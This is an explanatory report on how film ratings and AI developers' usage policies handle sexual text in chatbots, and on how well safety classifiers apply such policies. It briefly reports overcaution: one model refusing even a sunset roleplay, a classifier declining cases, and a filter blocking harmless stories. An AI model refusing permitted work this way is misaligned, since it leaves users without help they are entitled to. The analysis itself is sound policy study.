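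Most of the raters' decisions depend on context, but a few rules involve counting. A film that uses one of the harsher sexual words once, as an expletive, must get at least a PG-13. A second use requires an R, and so does a single use in a sexual sense. The raters can override this rule by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept the film as a PG-13. The list of words changes over time. NBC Los Angeles reports that a PG-13 film can now contain one use of a compound expletive that the board once treated as sexual.

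### Levels that a developer could borrow

The board also publishes *Common Descriptor Elements*, a Motion Picture Association guide to the short descriptions that accompany its ratings, such as "some suggestive material". The guide sets out roughly what each rating allows. Scott Young, who served on the board for more than 30 years, called it "the most information that they've ever given out" (Deseret News, 2025). This table applies the guide's levels for sexual content to the sea voyage, in which both characters are adults.

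| Rating | Sexual content | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| G | None | The passenger and the navigator study a chart |
| PG | Flirting, kissing, innuendo | They kiss on deck |
| PG-13 | Direct references; brief activity without detail | The narrator mentions that they slept together |
| R | Realistic or graphic activity | The narrator describes the night in detail |

These levels suit text fairly well because they depend mostly on how much detail a scene contains. A developer could put them in a system prompt or use them to train a classifier, and many American parents would have a rough idea of what they meant. The guide's rules on nudity are harder to adapt because they depend on what the camera shows and for how long, while a sentence can say that somebody is naked without describing anything.

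The board's approach to theme may be the most useful part. Under the guide, a film's subject alone cannot raise its rating above PG-13, but how the film depicts that subject can. The guide's examples of themes include sex education, sexual orientation, grief and divorce. A chatbot that followed this rule could answer a 14-year-old's questions about contraception or being gay. Meta's practice may be narrower. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), the company's assistant may decline certain questions and sometimes refers teenagers to other resources.

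### Rating a chat that has not finished

The board rates only completed films, and a studio can't use one version's rating for a different version. Every conversation with a chatbot is a different version, so a PG-13 rating for one chat would not carry over to the next. The head of the board can advise a studio in advance on a script, which is a little like reviewing a system prompt, but the raters disregard that advice when they rate the finished film.

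Meta applies its test to individual replies, so it doesn't need a finished work to judge. But some content is acceptable in a PG-13 film only in small amounts. Under the guide, any sexual activity in a PG-13 film should be brief or infrequent, and enough mild swearing can raise a film from PG to PG-13. If a hundred replies in a row were each at the upper limit of what a PG-13 film could include, every reply would pass Meta's test, but the conversation as a whole would be stronger than a PG-13 film.

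To prevent this, the software would need to keep a running total, and somebody would have to decide when to reset it. A teenager who chats for half an hour every evening for 30 days would chat for 15 hours, as long as seven and a half two-hour films. If the chatbot may use one strong expletive per "film", its limit for the month would be one if the full history counts as a film, about seven if every two hours of chat does, or thirty if each session does. The developer must also decide whether the teenager's own swearing counts, since in a film every character's words do. Allowing no strong expletives would be simpler, although stricter than PG-13.

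Gradual escalation is another problem. When a studio submits several versions of a film, the head of the board can space out the screenings so that raters don't get used to the content. A teenager whose chatbot makes each scene slightly bolder than the last may get used to it in the same way. A filter that compared each reply only with the previous one would miss the overall change.

### A character who speaks to the viewer

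The guide puts flirting and kissing at PG, one level below PG-13, Meta's default for teenagers. That makes sense for a film, where a 14-year-old watches one character flirt with another, but in a roleplay the chatbot flirts with the 14-year-old. Some of the milder flirting that Meta's internal document allowed might therefore have met the film-based standard that the company announced two months later.

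A film also places its dialogue within a story. A PG-13 drama might show an adult flattering a child so that the audience sees he is dangerous, and the raters would know how the story ends. If a chatbot writes the same flattery to a child, the child gets it without the story that reveals the danger. The guide also allows discussion of suicide as a theme, but a viewer at risk of suicide can't ask a film for advice, as a user can ask a chatbot.

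Meta used other limits alongside film ratings. Three days after the first announcement, Mosseri and Wang (2025) wrote in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* that teenagers could talk only to a limited group of AI characters, about topics such as education, sports and hobbies, but "not romance". The characters also had to avoid age-inappropriate discussions of self-harm, suicide and disordered eating, and direct teenagers to support when appropriate. The rule against romance is stricter than the film test, because it excludes a kiss that a PG film could show.

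A New Mexico judge imposed a similar rule. The state had sued Meta over harm to children, and the judge heard its public nuisance claim without a jury in May 2026 (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In August, according to KSL NewsRadio, he ordered Meta to prevent children in the state from having "romantic or sexualized" interactions with its chatbots. He also ordered it to stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child.

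The first part of the order depends on who is taking part in the romance, regardless of how explicit it is. It covers only New Mexico and has no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal, PBS reports. Meta then reached a settlement with 51 other attorneys general. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement lacked his state's direct ban on such romantic interactions, according to *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026).

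In Fairplay's *Statement on Meta Allowing Parents to See Topics Their Teens Ask* (2026), Josh Golin, who runs the child-advocacy group, accuses Meta of using chatbots to keep young people on its platforms by encouraging "unhealthy emotional connections to bots". The statement gives no evidence of how often this happens. If he is right, film ratings would not help, because a chatbot could encourage such an attachment with replies that would all be rated G.

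### What Meta has and has not tested

In January 2026 Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause also covers users who say they are adults but whom Meta's software flags as likely teenagers. Fortune (2026) notes that Meta made the announcement days before the New Mexico trial and gave no date for the new characters, which would keep to topics like sports and education. Until they arrive, the 13+ standard matters mainly for Meta AI, the general assistant, which teenagers can still use.

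Meta lets parents who supervise a teenager's account see which topics the teenager raised with its assistant over the past week, but not the conversations. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta extended this in October 2026 to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can also choose a stricter setting called Limited Content. The topics are broad, such as "School", "Travel" and "Writing". The sea voyage might appear under "Writing" whether the characters kissed or only discussed the chart. Parents would learn more from a description like those the film board uses, but the teenager would have less privacy.

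Meta commissioned Alice, a safety company formerly called ActiveFence, to test Teen Accounts. Meta's *New 13+ Content Settings for Teen Accounts Expanding Globally* (2026) reports that accounts on the default setting saw 68% less mature content than teenagers' accounts on a competing service, and accounts on the stricter Limited Content setting saw 96% less, or about an eighth as much as the default. Alice also found that the mature content on Instagram was less intense than that in films rated 13+. The reported results cover posts, searches and account settings, but not the chatbots' replies.

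Meta also asks parents to rate posts, which is its closest equivalent to a ratings board. By June 2026 hundreds of thousands of parents had rated more than 15 million pieces of content. In an April survey of Facebook posts recommended to teenagers, fewer than 2% were posts that most parents considered inappropriate, so a post that 45% of parents objected to would not count toward that figure. The survey also did not cover conversations.

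Parents could judge conversations in the same way. Adult testers could pose as 14-year-olds, hold long chats with Meta AI and sometimes invite it to flirt. A panel of parents would then read each transcript in full, as the film board watches a whole film. Researchers should ask the panel for a rating and also ask whether the chatbot ever treated the user as a romantic partner, since it could do that without writing anything stronger than PG.

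## What do developers' usage policies say about sexual text, and what do they leave open?

Meta's film-based standard is for teenagers, but most developers also limit what their models write for adults. They set these limits in a usage policy, the published rules that customers accept when they open an account. Customers who break them can lose the account. A user can obey the policy and still get a refusal, because the developer also trains the model to behave in certain ways. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a separate document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the Model Spec covers the model, the usage policies cover the people who use it, and monitoring and other parts of the product add further controls.

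### The rules in force in late 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the broadest ban. The version of its *Usage Policy* online in late November 2026 forbids customers to "depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts", to generate content related to sexual fetishes or fantasies, to depict incest or bestiality, or to "engage in erotic chats". That section has no exception for art, education or science. Other sections do have exceptions, such as the rule against fake personas, which does not apply to clearly disclosed parody, satire and fiction.

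Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans "sexually explicit content" and gives one example, content created for pornography or sexual gratification. The policy's last sentence lets Google make exceptions to any of its rules for "educational, documentary, scientific, or artistic considerations", or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, contain no general ban on sexual text about adults. Customers may not use the company's services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content", for sexualising anyone under 18, for exposing minors to graphic sexual content, or for "underaged sexual or violent roleplay". OpenAI can exempt partners from some rules case by case, but there is no general exception for novelists.

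OpenAI's Model Spec has been stricter than its usage policies. Wilkins reports in *OpenAI Says It Will Move to Allow Smut* that, under a February 2025 revision, "only sexual content involving minors is considered prohibited". But "prohibited" was the strictest category, for content that no context could excuse. The 2025 versions put erotica in a second category, which the model was to avoid except in scientific, historical, news, creative or other suitable contexts. This rule applied to text as well as audio and images.

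SpaceXSI, the part of SpaceX that was formerly xAI, runs the Grok chatbot. Its August Acceptable Use Policy (SpaceXSI, 2026) forbids sexualising children, altering pictures of real people to undress them, and "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The policy has no rule on sexual fiction about invented adults. xAI's January 2025 policy had separate, adjacent clauses on pornographic likenesses and on privacy and publicity rights. The new policy lists such likenesses as an example of violating those rights, which suggests that the ban on them protects real people, not fictional characters.

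SpaceXSI also warns in its *Terms of Service* (2026) that a user who chooses certain features or types suggestive language may get dialogue that involves "sexual situations". Users can be as young as 13 if a parent agrees, though the company promises safeguards for minors where the law requires them. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2026) assessed Grok in January and found that its companion characters engaged in erotic roleplay.

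Character.AI's community guidelines for people who create and use its characters prohibit sexual content, according to ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines* (2026), an archive record from May. A second ConductAtlas record shows that the guidelines still provided for a more restricted model for users under 18. This was odd because the company had announced in October 2025 that it was barring minors from open-ended chats with its characters. Fortune (2025) reported that the company hoped this would set a precedent for putting teenagers' safety first.

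The table compares the usage policies of the four general-purpose developers.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit text about invented adults | No general ban | Banned | Banned | No ban |
| Does the rule name text? | No | Only "chats" | No | No |
| Separate rule for erotic dialogue | Only for "underaged" roleplay | Yes, "erotic chats" | No | No |
| Exceptions | Individual partners | None for sexual content | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit | None |
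| Unit of assessment | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sexual content about minors | Banned | Banned, explicitly including fiction and roleplay | Banned | Banned |
| How to decide a character's age | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Extra permission for verified adults | None | None | None | None |

None of the four policies has an exclusion for text-only content like the one in Britain's Online Safety Act. Their rules refer to "content", "outputs" or "use", which cover text as well as pictures, though SpaceXSI's clause on likenesses fits pictures better.

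None of the policies allows more sexual text to users who prove they are adults. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* restricts Anthropic's own apps to people aged 18 and over, so their users should all be adults. Anthropic's ban on explicit text therefore has nothing to do with keeping it from children who use those apps. Other companies that build products for minors on Anthropic's models must follow additional guidelines.

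### When is a story a chat?

Most of the policies treat a short story and a roleplay alike. Anthropic bans "erotic chats" separately, but its other bans would already cover any chat that depicts a sex act, so the term matters most for milder exchanges. If the passenger and the navigator flirt for fifty turns and never go further than a kiss, someone could still call the conversation erotic. The same text as a chapter of a novel would be harder to bring under any of Anthropic's four prohibitions.

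An earlier version of Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* gave "sexual chatbots" as an example of content created for sexual gratification. Google dropped the example when it rewrote the policy, but said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the rewrite added no new policies and did not change enforcement. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, which covers a set of medical models, still has the old wording. Sexual chatbots are presumably still forbidden under the general policy too, but a customer who reads only that policy would have to infer it.

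For teenagers, OpenAI distinguishes between explicit content and romantic dialogue. In December 2025, it added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). Three months later, it released model instructions that other developers can use to protect teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Releases Prompt-Based Safety Policies For Teens* (2026) lists the subjects they cover, including "graphic sexual content" and, as a separate item, "romantic or violent roleplay". A developer who adopts both can stop a chatbot from courting a 14-year-old, even in language that a film board would rate PG.

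### Where the wording comes from

Of these companies, only the maker of AI Dungeon acknowledges its borrowing from older standards. In AI Dungeon, players type what their characters do and a model continues the story. The game rates its content by age, and its guidebook describes the Teen level as suitable for readers aged 13 and above and "comparable with" PG-13 for films and the equivalent ratings on two video-game scales, the American ESRB and the European PEGI. Examples at the level below include friendly vampires who help their community and someone learning to cope with stage fright. These examples describe subject matter, so they suit a written story better than rules about what a camera shows.

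Google almost certainly took its four grounds for an exception from YouTube, which it owns. YouTube has long allowed some material that would otherwise break its rules if the context is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic, a list its staff and users shorten to "EDSA". The generative AI policy uses the same four words in the same order. Google did not mention YouTube when it announced the rewrite, and it listed the exceptions slightly differently, as educational, artistic, journalistic or academic.

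The link to the *Miller* test is much weaker. *Miller* protects works with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and Google's exception shares only "artistic" and "scientific" with that list. A company that wanted to exempt museums and medical schools might choose those two words without drawing on *Miller*. Google also left out "serious", which could make its exception easier to meet than *Miller*'s.

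In another way, the exception is harder to use than the one in obscenity law. A book with serious value is not obscene, so a judge cannot choose to convict its publisher. Google's earlier policy worked similarly. Its ban did "not include" content created for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes, so a novelist could have argued that her chapter was outside the rule. Under the current wording, Google "may" make an exception, so she can only ask for one.

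Several rules judge sexual material by its purpose. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the test is whether someone produced the content solely or principally for sexual arousal. YouTube's *Nudity & Sexual Content Policy* bars depictions of sexual acts "meant for sexual gratification", and an earlier Anthropic policy used the same phrase in its ban. No published document connects Anthropic's wording to YouTube's, and the phrase is common enough for the two companies to have chosen it separately. Anthropic has since dropped the phrase. This made its rule simpler to apply, because a reader can see whether a page depicts a sex act without having to guess its purpose. It also means an author can no longer defend an explicit scene by arguing that it had a different purpose.

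SpaceXSI's warning to users resembles the labels on American television programmes for suggestive dialogue, coarse language, sexual situations and violence. The company's terms refer to "suggestive or coarse language" from the user and to "coarse language, crude humor, sexual situations, or violence" in the reply. SpaceXSI doesn't mention television, so this too is only a resemblance.

YouTube also bans clips taken from ordinary films "in order to isolate sexual content", even if the film itself is acceptable on the site. It judges the extract as a separate work with its own purpose, whereas under the old Hicklin rule a prosecutor could condemn a whole book because of an extract. A developer could take a similar approach to a user who asks only for the love scenes of a novel, though that user may have written the other chapters without help.

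### AI Dungeon and the eight-year-old laptop

Latitude, the Utah company that makes the game AI Dungeon, learned in 2021 how difficult it is to enforce even a rule that almost everybody accepts. It was then using OpenAI's GPT-3 model. OpenAI found that some players were producing stories about sexual encounters with children, and told Latitude to act. In late April, Latitude began testing a filter on some players without telling them in advance.

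The filter also interrupted stories that had nothing to do with sex or children. Wired reported complaints that mentioning an "8-year-old laptop" triggered a warning. A filter that flags low ages without checking what they describe would make this mistake.

Players were at least as angry about privacy. Latitude planned to have its staff read flagged stories, including ones that players had never shared. Many players regarded these as private fiction, and some cancelled their subscriptions or left hostile reviews in app stores. Latitude replied that it would not tolerate sexual content about minors but would still allow consensual sexual stories about adults. It admitted that it should have told players about the test, and that technical limits had led the filter to block some content by mistake.

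The two complaints were connected, because every false alarm could put an innocent player's story in front of an employee. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 stories break the rule, and a filter catches 95 of them but also flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 1,998 acceptable stories, so staff would read about 21 private stories that broke no rule for each one that did. Latitude could reduce that number by improving the filter. It could also let the filter block a passage without sending the story to anyone, but then no employee would notice mistakes like the one about the laptop.

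AI Dungeon's *Community Guidelines*, an older set of rules, count content as unsuitable for work if it "either references or depicts outright sexual content or behavior". That would include a narrator's remark that two characters spent the night together. The guidelines leave disputes and "gray areas" to the moderators' discretion.

### OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults

In May 2024, when it published the original Model Spec, OpenAI first raised the possibility of allowing erotica and other adult material, but its staff did not want to call this pornography. Asked whether users might one day be able to make porn, the employee who led the work on the document said it "depends on your definition of porn" (Brown 2024, *OpenAI Is Open To AI-Generated Erotica…but Not 'Porn'*). The article's subtitle calls the company's statements confusing. American judges also had trouble defining pornography.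 In *Jacobellis*, Justice Stewart declined to define hard-core pornography and wrote that he knew it when he saw it.

Wilkins writes that users who had spent months asking for looser rules welcomed the February 2025 revision. OpenAI first said when ChatGPT would follow eight months later, on 14 October 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company would allow erotica for verified adults from December, under the principle that it should "treat adult users like adults".

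The "adult mode", as people came to call it, was to produce text but no images. That limit would have mattered in Britain, where the Online Safety Act does not require age checks for written pornography. OpenAI planned to check ages anyway. It was developing software to estimate a user's age, partly from how they used ChatGPT, so that not every adult would have to show identity documents.

OpenAI missed its December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026 so that it could improve the age estimates. In March it postponed the launch again to work on improvements that it thought more users wanted. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company's outside advisers on wellbeing had objected to the plan because they feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would gain access to the sexual content. The age-estimation software had also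 been mistaking some minors for adults. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely after staff and investors raised concerns about the effect of sexual AI content on society.

An accurate age check would keep children out, but it wouldn't help a lonely adult who comes to depend on the chatbot. If the advisers were right about dependence, limiting the feature to text would not have helped much either, since people form attachments through conversation. Novels raise both problems less, which may be why OpenAI's critics said little about explicit fiction itself.

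OpenAI has not revived the plan. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Manaus, Brazil, newspaper, reported in September that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. The usage policies that OpenAI updated in October contain no adult tier. The company's summary of that update mentions rules on training other models, protections for children and teenagers, and high-stakes uses, but not erotica.

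For adult mode, OpenAI would have had to tell its models which scenes only a verified adult may read and which a 17-year-old may read too, but it never published that boundary. A kiss and an explicit sex scene are easy to sort, but many love scenes fall between them.

### Cases on which careful readers could disagree

OpenAI has proposed a good test for the rules in its Model Spec, and the test works for any usage policy. One person should be able to take a realistic prompt and write a reply that a second person "recognizes as clearly inside or outside the lines", with some allowance for judgement at the margins. The cases below are ordinary requests, but two people who had read the same policy carefully could disagree about each of them.

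A midwife asks Claude for a leaflet about resuming sex after childbirth, including which positions are likely to hurt less. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to "depict" sexual intercourse. A lenient reader would say that medical advice explains an act without depicting it, and that the policy's opening gives its purpose as preventing real-world harm. A stricter reader could reply that Anthropic wrote exceptions into other sections but not this one. The lenient reading is more sensible, because the policy elsewhere exempts general health education from some of its strictest requirements. However, the midwife has to infer this from a part of the policy about something else.

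Google's rule depends on the purpose of the content, but a chatbot's reply can have several purposes. A romance writer may want the widow's scene mainly to move her readers, but also to arouse them a little, while the company that runs the app wants to keep her subscription. If only the writer's main purpose counts, the scene is probably acceptable. If any sexual purpose counts, the scene is banned, though Google might make an artistic exception. According to the enforcement page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, the company uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for activity that suggests misuse, but neither can see what the writer intended.

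Google's rule is even less certain because Google doesn't specify whether "content" means a single reply or the whole story. In the sea voyage, twelve of 200 turns are explicit. A reviewer who judged only the navigator's most explicit reply, which contains little besides sex, could easily conclude that its purpose was sexual gratification. The purpose of the whole story is more likely to be storytelling. The other three companies' policies leave the same question open, and each of the four companies could settle it in a sentence.

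All four policies forbid sexualising minors, and Anthropic's defines a minor as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction, but they don't explain what counts as evidence of a fictional character's age. Suppose the passenger in the sea voyage is travelling to her first post as a governess, and the user has not given her age. In the 1820s she might have been 17 or 35. One careful reader would treat her as an adult, since she has an adult's job and nothing in the story suggests otherwise. Another would rule out any sexual scene until the user had established that she was an adult, and might not accept an age given only after the model asked. In Mastrosa's case, the Australian court looked past the age stated in the novel.

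In the governess case, caution is the better choice for a developer. If the model wrongly treats an adult character as a minor, the user loses a scene but can continue the voyage. The opposite mistake produces sexual text about a minor, the one kind that every company bans. But the caution has to apply only to sexual content, not to everything the character does. Otherwise the software will repeat the laptop problem by blocking even a scene in which the governess buys a cup of tea.

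OpenAI's phrase "underaged sexual or violent roleplay" could mean roleplay by a minor or roleplay about one. It probably means roleplay by a user under 18, because it appears in a list about teenagers' use of the company's products. On that reading, a 16-year-old may not write a duel between two adult musketeers. On the other reading, the duel is allowed, but an adult may not write a snowball fight between schoolboys that ends in a bloody nose. A separate clause bans sexualising children, so sexual roleplay about a minor is forbidden on either reading, but it remains unclear which violent roleplay is forbidden.

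The same company bans using its services for "sexual violence", but it is unclear whether the ban covers fiction. Suppose a crime novelist wants help with a chapter in which a woman testifies in court about an assault, without graphic detail. The clause is in a list of harmful acts, such as threats and harassment, so it may be aimed at real-world conduct. But the list also includes the "promotion" of suicide, which people can do in a story, and a cautious employee might want to exclude every depiction of sexual violence. The 2025 versions of the Model Spec would have favoured the novelist, since they allowed for creative contexts.

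SpaceXSI's policy leaves unclear whose likeness counts. A request to Grok for a passionate letter from Napoleon to Joséphine involves two real people, both dead for two centuries. A lawyer would probably say that neither has any privacy or publicity right left to violate, and that a letter does not show anyone's likeness, but a non-lawyer might take "persons" to mean any recognisable human being and "depicting" to include words. Which reading is right would matter more for a request about a living singer, whose reputation an explicit story could damage.

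### The reasons for leaving room for judgement

OpenAI says it doesn't try to cover everything because no set of rules can foresee every request, and because many situations have no single answer that everybody would accept as morally right. It compares the Model Spec to a constitution, which states principles and some firm rules but needs something like case law to resolve the hard cases. For those cases, OpenAI gives the model lists of considerations to balance, "without pretending there is a single mechanical rule", and a few sample prompts, most with a good reply and a bad one.

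The company holds that a model needs rules as well as judgement. It argues that intelligence alone cannot determine which trade-offs a model should make, and that the public could not debate what a model should refuse if the only rule were "be helpful and safe". It also argues for more specific guidance because a model seldom has full information about the user's situation. The romance writer's case supports that argument, since a model that cannot determine her purpose would do better with a rule about what the text contains, even if the rule is cruder.

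The Model Spec is weaker than case law at explaining individual decisions. In *Kois*, the U.S. Supreme Court explained why the poem was protected, and later defendants could quote the explanation. A user whose love scene stops at the cabin door may learn only that the model won't continue. OpenAI and SpaceXSI let customers appeal account suspensions, and Anthropic invites reports about unsuitable output and says that a blocked reply does not by itself mean the user broke the rules. These procedures can correct a mistake for one person, but they don't produce a published decision for the next user with the same question.

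Sample rulings could fill some of the gap, as Meta's did for its contractors, if the company publishes them and chooses them well. OpenAI's article prints one about a business plan for a tobacco company, with an acceptable reply that helps with the plan and an unacceptable one that lectures the user first. A similar pair for the governess could be written without explicit language. In one reply the model would continue the voyage without romance, and in the other it would assume that she is an adult. The pair would show users how the company decides a character's age.

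## Can models and filters apply these standards consistently?

Even if a company published a clear ruling on the governess, its software would still have to apply it. A written policy affects what users read in two places, the first of which is the model's training. People or other models grade sample replies against the policy, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the highly graded ones more likely. When a user asks for a love scene, the reply depends mostly on what the model learned from those grades. If the graders disagreed about a kiss on deck, the model learned from conflicting grades.

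The second place to apply these standards is the classifier that many services run alongside the model. If the classifier takes the written policy as input, the company can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the chatbot.

### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Suppose the policy allows romance but not explicit detail, and in the latest reply the navigator takes the passenger's hand. The software sends the classifier a single text containing an instruction to look for violations, the policy, the reply and a request for a verdict. The classifier is usually a language model too, and its answer is often just the word "safe" or "unsafe". The software shows the reply if the probability of "unsafe" is 3% and blocks it if the probability is 97%.

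Some classifiers learn one fixed policy in training and may not apply a different one well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's classifier Llama Guard 4 on posts that human annotators had judged harmless, from news organisations, universities, governments and similar bodies. Llama Guard flagged 15% of the posts under its own policy and 4% when given the rules of the social network Bluesky. A general-purpose Llama model given the same Bluesky rules flagged only 2%.

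### Four models and the same requests

*Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (Lai, 2025), the most direct comparison of chatbots on sexual text, tested four models in April and May 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Twenty of the 32 prompts asked for roleplay, with five at each of four levels, rising from watching a sunset together to a graphic request. The other twelve were questions about sexuality or unrelated subjects. Lai scored each roleplay reply from 0, for a flat refusal, to 4, for a description of sexual activity.

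Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused all twenty requests, including the one involving a sunset. GPT-4o wrote the romantic scenes and steered more explicit requests towards milder content. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied at the first two steps, gave mixed replies at the third and refused everything at the fourth. DeepSeek-V3's replies followed no clear pattern. Gemini and DeepSeek both scored 4 on one mildly suggestive request, but on a more explicit one Gemini scored 3 and DeepSeek scored 1.

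Each company had its own rules, so differences between companies are not evidence of inconsistency. Claude was perfectly consistent, though its replies would have been useless to a romance writer. DeepSeek's replies are better evidence of inconsistency, because it treated similar requests differently and sometimes said it would stay respectful before describing intimate touching. Even these replies are hard to score, since Lai cites one first as a refusal and later as an example of this mixed response. Five prompts per step is also a small sample for models whose output varies from run to run.

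### Policies with exceptions

Unlike Lai's study, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a policy to follow. Each model received a conversation and a numbered list of rules, and had to identify which rules the chatbot had broken. The 1,000 conversations averaged about 13 turns and covered ten subjects, including sexual content. At the first level, the model could check each of about 16 rules separately. At the second, the list grew to about 29 because it included exceptions and conditions that changed how other rules applied. The third level restated such policies in invented terms. The table shows how often a model identified exactly the right set of broken rules.

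| Model, June 2026 | Separate rules | With exceptions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58% | 30% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54% | 35% | 13% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 39% | 2% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 47% | 42% | 8% |

These scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because one mistake anywhere on the list counts as a failure. If a model judged 96% of individual rules correctly and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 16 right a little over half the time and all 29 right about a third of the time. GPT-5.5's drop at the second level is therefore about what the longer list alone would cause. But gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI classifier designed to read whatever policy a company supplies, fell to 2%, when the longer list alone would have left it at about 18%. Its score recovered when the researchers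 asked about one rule at a time and supplied the other rules that affected that rule.

At the second level, most models made more mistakes on exceptions than on any other kind of rule. They often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to fit, even though the rest of the conversation showed that the exception did not apply. Another common mistake was matching a word without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it. A classifier with this fault might flag the navigator for saying he had never kissed the captain's daughter.

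GPT-5.5 also declined to judge 7.9% of the cases, which the scores leave out, while Gemini 3.5 Flash declined 0.4%. A company using GPT-5.5 as a filter would need another way to decide the cases it declines.

The test's labels are also imperfect. Language models wrote the conversations and the rules and voted on the correct labels, and human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they sampled. If even 2% of the labels were wrong, a perfect judge would match all 29 labels only 56% of the time. Zhang and colleagues did not give the test to people, so the models' scores cannot be compared with those of trained human moderators.

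### Levels of severity

A yes-or-no label does not distinguish a love scene from a medical leaflet if both are labelled "unsafe". *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a scale from 0 (safe) to 4, with a separate version for each of 11 subjects. The table summarises the scale for sexual content. Its last two columns show how often two classifiers flagged replies at each level, across all 11 subjects.

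| Level | Sexual content | BingoGuard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Education, anatomy, statistics, romance without explicit detail | 19% | 10% |
| 2 | Personal problems, brief nudity in art or fiction, general advice | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | Fantasies, detailed but softer description, advertisements for condoms | 95% | 77% |
| 4 | The most explicit description, extreme or illegal acts, promotion of commercial sex | 97% | 75% |

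The low rates at level 1 are mostly good news, since that level includes sexual-health education and would include the kiss on deck. A company could use the scale to set different limits by age, perhaps level 1 for teenagers and level 3 for adults. A film board's bands serve a similar purpose, but this scale measures more than how explicit a text is. For example, a condom advertisement is at level 3, above a film with a brief nude scene, so a limit of level 2 would block some material that a company might want teenagers to see.

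Blocking only the replies that a yes-or-no classifier rates most likely to be unsafe would not reliably catch the most serious ones. When Yin and colleagues looked at unsafe replies, Llama Guard 3's average probability for "unsafe" was above 90% at every severity level and did not rise steadily with severity. The probability measures how likely a reply is to break a rule, and it can be as high for a mild violation as for a serious one. In the same March 2025 results, BingoGuard scored 78 out of 100 at identifying the severity level, on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. GPT-4o, which was given five examples, scored 54.

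### Rules or examples?

A company can give a classifier its policy as written rules or as past decisions, like the sample rulings Meta gave contractors. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts, including 1,000 chosen at random. Their annotators found that 2.7% of the random posts broke Bluesky's rules.

When given the full written policy, Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the posts that broke the rules, and 55% of the posts it flagged were real violations. When given ten typical examples of each type of violation instead, it again found 67%, and 53% of its flags were correct. The difference between 55% and 53% means little because only about 27 of the random posts broke the rules. Both methods found far more violations than Bluesky's own system, which caught 12%.

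Detailed written rules mainly prevented false alarms. Models given only a short description of each label flagged too many posts, and adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number they flagged. Examples helped less when the researchers picked those most similar to the post under review, although a lawyer would normally want the closest precedent. With so many similar violations among the examples, the models flagged too many posts.

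This may not have been a fair test of using examples, because the examples came from Bluesky's past decisions, and the annotators disagreed with about one in six of the decisions they checked. A company that chose its examples carefully might get better results.

Bluesky's sexual labels describe pictures, so these results do not directly show how well either method would work on a love scene. The benefit of stating exceptions probably carries over to text, since it appeared across the whole policy. Degree may also be hard to judge in text, as two models often agreed that a post was sexual but disagreed about whether to call it suggestive or pornographic. The cost comparison is less likely to carry over. Adding examples multiplied the running cost by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6, largely because the examples included pictures. Short written examples would be cheaper, but ten complete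 roleplays of 200 turns might not be.

### One turn or the whole conversation

The annotators judged each Bluesky post without the thread around it. A filter that judges a roleplay this way misses whatever the earlier turns establish, such as a character's age. According to *TRACE* (2026), the original Llama Guard 3 scores individual messages. Its successor can read a longer conversation, but *LLaVAShield* (2025) reports that the model judges only the last speaker, so researchers had to run it twice to assess both the user and the chatbot.

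More filters now use context, including several deployed systems described in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026). There is some reason to want this. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) ran 6,300 simulated conversations with seven models, all now old, and found that harm increased with conversation length. However, longer conversations also have more turns in which something can go wrong.

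Courts applying the whole-work rule can use context to excuse an explicit passage, but a filter may use it to block a harmless one. For its tests, *TRACE* adapted Llama Guard 3 to read whole conversations and instructed it to treat a message that seems harmless by itself as unsafe if the conversation is "steering toward harmful content". If a company banned explicit scenes, such a filter might block the kiss on deck because of what seemed likely to happen in the cabin.

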